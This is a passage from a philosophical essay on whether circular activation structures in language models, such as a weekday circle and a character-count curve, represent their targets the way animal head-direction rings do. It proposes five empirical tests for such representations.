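A ring can also match its target before it becomes an attractor. O'Reilly-Shah (2026), in *Neural Manifolds as Crystallized Embeddings*, considers recurrent networks in which nearby states converge, so that the network forgets where it started and its activity eventually depends only on its input. Under certain smoothness conditions, a typical network like this reproduces the shape of whatever drives it if the network has more than twice as many dimensions as that shape. A ring has one dimension, so a network with three is enough. Such a network cannot hold a heading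 in the dark, because without input all its states converge to the same one.

O'Reilly-Shah proposes that connections between cells that are active together change until the ring sustains itself. Researchers don't yet know whether this learning settles on the right connections. If it does, a young animal's ring would match its head direction before the ring became an attractor. A theory that ties content to use would give no reason to deny that the ring had content during that period, as long as the animal's behaviour already depended on the ring.

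A transformer's forward pass runs through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights, so there is no loop that could return a disturbed state to its place. Later layers can still cancel a disturbance, as they seem to do near each day on the weekday ring that Gupta and colleagues steered. This loosely resembles the six-neuron ring with weak excitation, which can hold only six directions, but the model's activity moves through different layers instead of settling over time. In any case, the activity favours seven states over a continuous ring.

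Generated text does provide a loop, because the model reads each word it has written before it writes the next. It can work out the day three days after Friday by writing "Saturday, Sunday, Monday". This is a form of path integration, and errors accumulate in the same way. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete fifty steps without an error only about 60% of the time. A date elsewhere in the text could then serve as a landmark to correct them. However, the loop passes through a word, so it can keep track of which of seven days it is but cannot sustain a position between two days, as a continuous ring would require.

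The weekday circle also lacks a velocity signal like the one that determines which way an animal's ring runs, and associations between words do not easily replace it. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the association between two months is the same in either order, so reversing the whole circle would leave every association between months unchanged. Each point comes from a particular word, which prevents confusion. The word "March" puts the activity at the point for March, so the model, unlike a fly, has no arbitrary offset to learn. The difficulty lies in the next step, in what connects the word with the month.

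### Words as evidence about the calendar

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can take over one side of the conversation. The octopus has no experience of coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot know what a message about coconuts means. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position with days and months.

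Williams adds that a model's activity might match the world only because it matches the statistics of text, which in turn match the world. This doubt applies to both the month circle and a sphere on which language models arrange celestial objects. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* derives the sphere from symmetries in how words occur together.

One can reply that text has these symmetries because the people who write it live with a calendar and a night sky. Words therefore carry information about both. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure of this,

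I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a diary entry is equally likely to come from any month. The uncertainty is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If the word "ski" narrows the choice to three equally likely months, log₂ 3 or about 1.6 bits remain, so the word carries 2 bits of information about the month.

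Williams sees a significant problem for this reply, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. This matters a great deal for a state that is supposed to represent the present, as the rat's ring does, since a novel set in December is no evidence of today's date. It matters less for the relations between months, because Christmas still comes shortly before New Year in the novel. The month circle is therefore a better candidate for representing the order of the months than for representing the current month.

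We cannot determine from information alone whether the content is the calendar or the text. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of someone who puts on glasses that flip the image. Their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet at first they reach the wrong way. To count this as misrepresentation, we have to consider how they use the information.

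Similarity of structure is no more decisive, and it is easier to find by chance in large models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) cites a proof by Gröger and colleagues that spurious correlations between activations and the properties researchers look for multiply as models grow. The weekday circle shows how this can happen, because in a space of six or more dimensions a linear map can send almost any seven points to the corners of a regular heptagon, in any order. Engels and colleagues searched five dimensions, where a linear fit to seven random points would still recover five sixths of the circle's variation on average. Their steering experiment and the theory based on word statistics are therefore better evidence for the circle than its neat appearance.

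### What training selects

Language models did not evolve, but they may still have content. Landau and Keren discuss this using Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on a strictly evolutionary theory nothing in its head represents anything. Shea answers that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. A language model receives a great deal of feedback in training, before anyone uses it.

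It is less clear what this feedback selects for. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and Williams points out that this rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A pretrained model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at predicting text but fail at naming the capital. Many models then train further on people's ratings of their answers. This rewards correct answers, so Williams thinks these models can have tasks that concern the world.

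The three models Gupta and colleagues studied are base models, which have had only pretraining. On Williams's account, their weekday circles can have a function only if they help to predict text. The circles could still have content about the calendar, because representing the calendar might be a good way to predict what people write about dates. But a circle can also have a function just by helping to predict which words occur near "Monday", as the circles in word embeddings do.

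*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) sets a higher standard for the kind of representation that theories of cognition usually aim to explain. An error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an outside observer. A mouse whose ring rotates to match a landmark plausibly meets this standard. A language model's errors changed its weights during training, but naming the wrong weekday after training does not change them, and the model can correct the mistake only if something in the text reveals it. A rat in complete darkness cannot detect its drift either, but it has a mechanism that will correct the ring when the lights come on.

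### Holding several points at once

Facchin's argument against activation spaces in *Neural Representations Unobserved* assumes that two states of the same space never occur together. This premise doesn't hold for a transformer. When a model reads "The shop closes on Monday and Thursday", the same layer can hold two points on the weekday circle at once, one at the Monday token and one at the Thursday token, and an attention head can compare them.

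Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention heads are powerful because they make relations between activations available to the rest of the computation. A standard recurrent network compresses its information into one state, and Mallory finds no operation in it that computes such relations.

If the points make up a map, the model would contain a complete map of the week only while processing a text that lists all seven days, and most sentences mention only one or two. If a text mentions Monday twice, two parts of the map correspond to the same day, which breaks Facchin's requirement of a one-to-one mapping. Mallory once accepted a similar requirement but now considers it strange, because a system of representation can reasonably have two symbols for one thing.

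The weekday circle fits better into what Facchin calls a structural space, in which a set of possible states matches a set of targets. The fly's heading ring belongs there too, although it needs a separate population of neurons to hold the goal. Holding two points at once makes it possible to compare them. It would take experiments to show whether a transformer compares points on its weekday circle.

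### Tests for an artificial ring

A test must specify both a vehicle and a content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of a model and sometimes for the property it represents. "The weekday feature" could thus mean either a plane in the activations or the days themselves.

On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in producing the behaviour. Harding, whose account Yetman discusses, also requires that the state could misrepresent. Yetman drops this requirement because someone who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, so accuracy does not guarantee success. The example is a good reason not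 to infer misrepresentation from every failure, but Harding's requirement still seems worth keeping, because if a state could never be wrong, nothing would distinguish the content "Monday" from "whatever produces this state".

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for states that resemble beliefs. A position on a ring need not be a belief, but uniformity is relevant to it as well, since a reading that holds for only one kind of prompt explains little. Together with the animal experiments, these accounts suggest five tests:

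1. *Occupied points.* If the ring is supposed to represent a continuous quantity, ordinary inputs should put activity all the way round it.
2. *Sensitivity to relations.* Later processing should respond to the distance or angle between points, and not only to which labelled point is active.
3. *Success.* The model should do worse at its task when researchers distort the match between the ring and its target.
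4. *Matching errors.* When the activity is off by a certain amount, the behaviour should be off by a corresponding amount.
5. *Range.* The same reading should explain behaviour on inputs that the model cannot have memorised.

The second and third tests come from Williams, who explains why a ring must pass both. The colours of neurons might happen to match some structure in the world, but no process in the brain responds to those colours. A frog's brain might respond to distances between activity patterns that happen to match the distances between asteroids, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog eats.

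Williams's best example of sensitivity is an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a model moves from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its activation. Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases.

Williams would test whether a model's success depends on its geometry matching the world or matching text by shifting the geometry towards each in turn and seeing which improves performance more. This requires a case where the two differ. For example, text may well pair Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Chen and colleagues did half of this experiment. They pushed activations for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, and two models became worse at naming the right country. But they did not try shifting the geometry towards text,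 and they scored the answers for truth although the models had only learned to predict text.

For the fifth test, Yetman describes a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data left out a quarter of the game tree, but the network still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games from the whole tree, which a memorised table of moves could not explain.

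### The weekday circle and the character count

The weekday circle fails the first test because ordinary text puts activity in seven clusters and almost never between them. At most, it represents seven separate days. The result on the second test is mixed. Steering shows that later layers respond to which day it is, but the addition that Feucht and colleagues traced does not use the angle between two days to count from one to the other. Transformers can use circles this way. Feucht and colleagues cite small ones that calculate with periodic patterns after being trained only on addition that wraps around like a clock.

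GPT-2 is evidence against the circle on the third test, since it has a weekday circle but answers few weekday questions correctly. The fourth test would be easy to run because models make plenty of mistakes. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama answered 86% of 49 weekday questions correctly, Qwen 77% and Mistral 59%. Suppose a model says that three days after Friday is Tuesday. If its activity for the starting day lies at Saturday on the circle, the mistake is already present there. If it lies at Friday, the mistake arose later, in the addition or in converting the result to a day. The fifth test needs different questions, because a model could memorise all 49 answers.

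The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku does better. It passes the first two tests because it has no large gaps and attention heads respond to the relation between the count and the line width. On the third, removing the curve specifically harms line breaking, which shows that the model depends on it for that task. Its range is good within the task, although the detailed evidence comes from one model. The octopus objection is less of a problem here because the characters are part of the text, so counting them requires no information about anything outside it.

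Substituting a different count can change whether the model breaks the line, but the evidence on matching errors could be more precise. The word "aluminum" needed ten characters, so it fits in a 50-character line only if the line has at most 40 characters so far. If the curve represents the count, the model's decision should switch as the substituted count passes 40, give or take the few characters by which decoders typically miss.

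Even this curve's content is not fully determined. If the model counted five characters too few on every line, it would register a true width of 50 as 45 and a true count of 42 as 37, but the difference would still be the correct 8. It would still break lines correctly, just as a fly steers correctly when its heading and its goal are offset by the same amount.

An error of scale, however, would cause wrong line breaks. If the model registered half of every count, it would calculate that four characters remained instead of eight, and would break the line before a six-character word that fits. Comparing the remaining space with the length of the next word therefore fixes the unit, but not the zero point. We have to rely on a point's correlation with the actual number of characters to say that it means 42 rather than 37, much as Shea relies on correlation to say which spot a place cell stands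 for.
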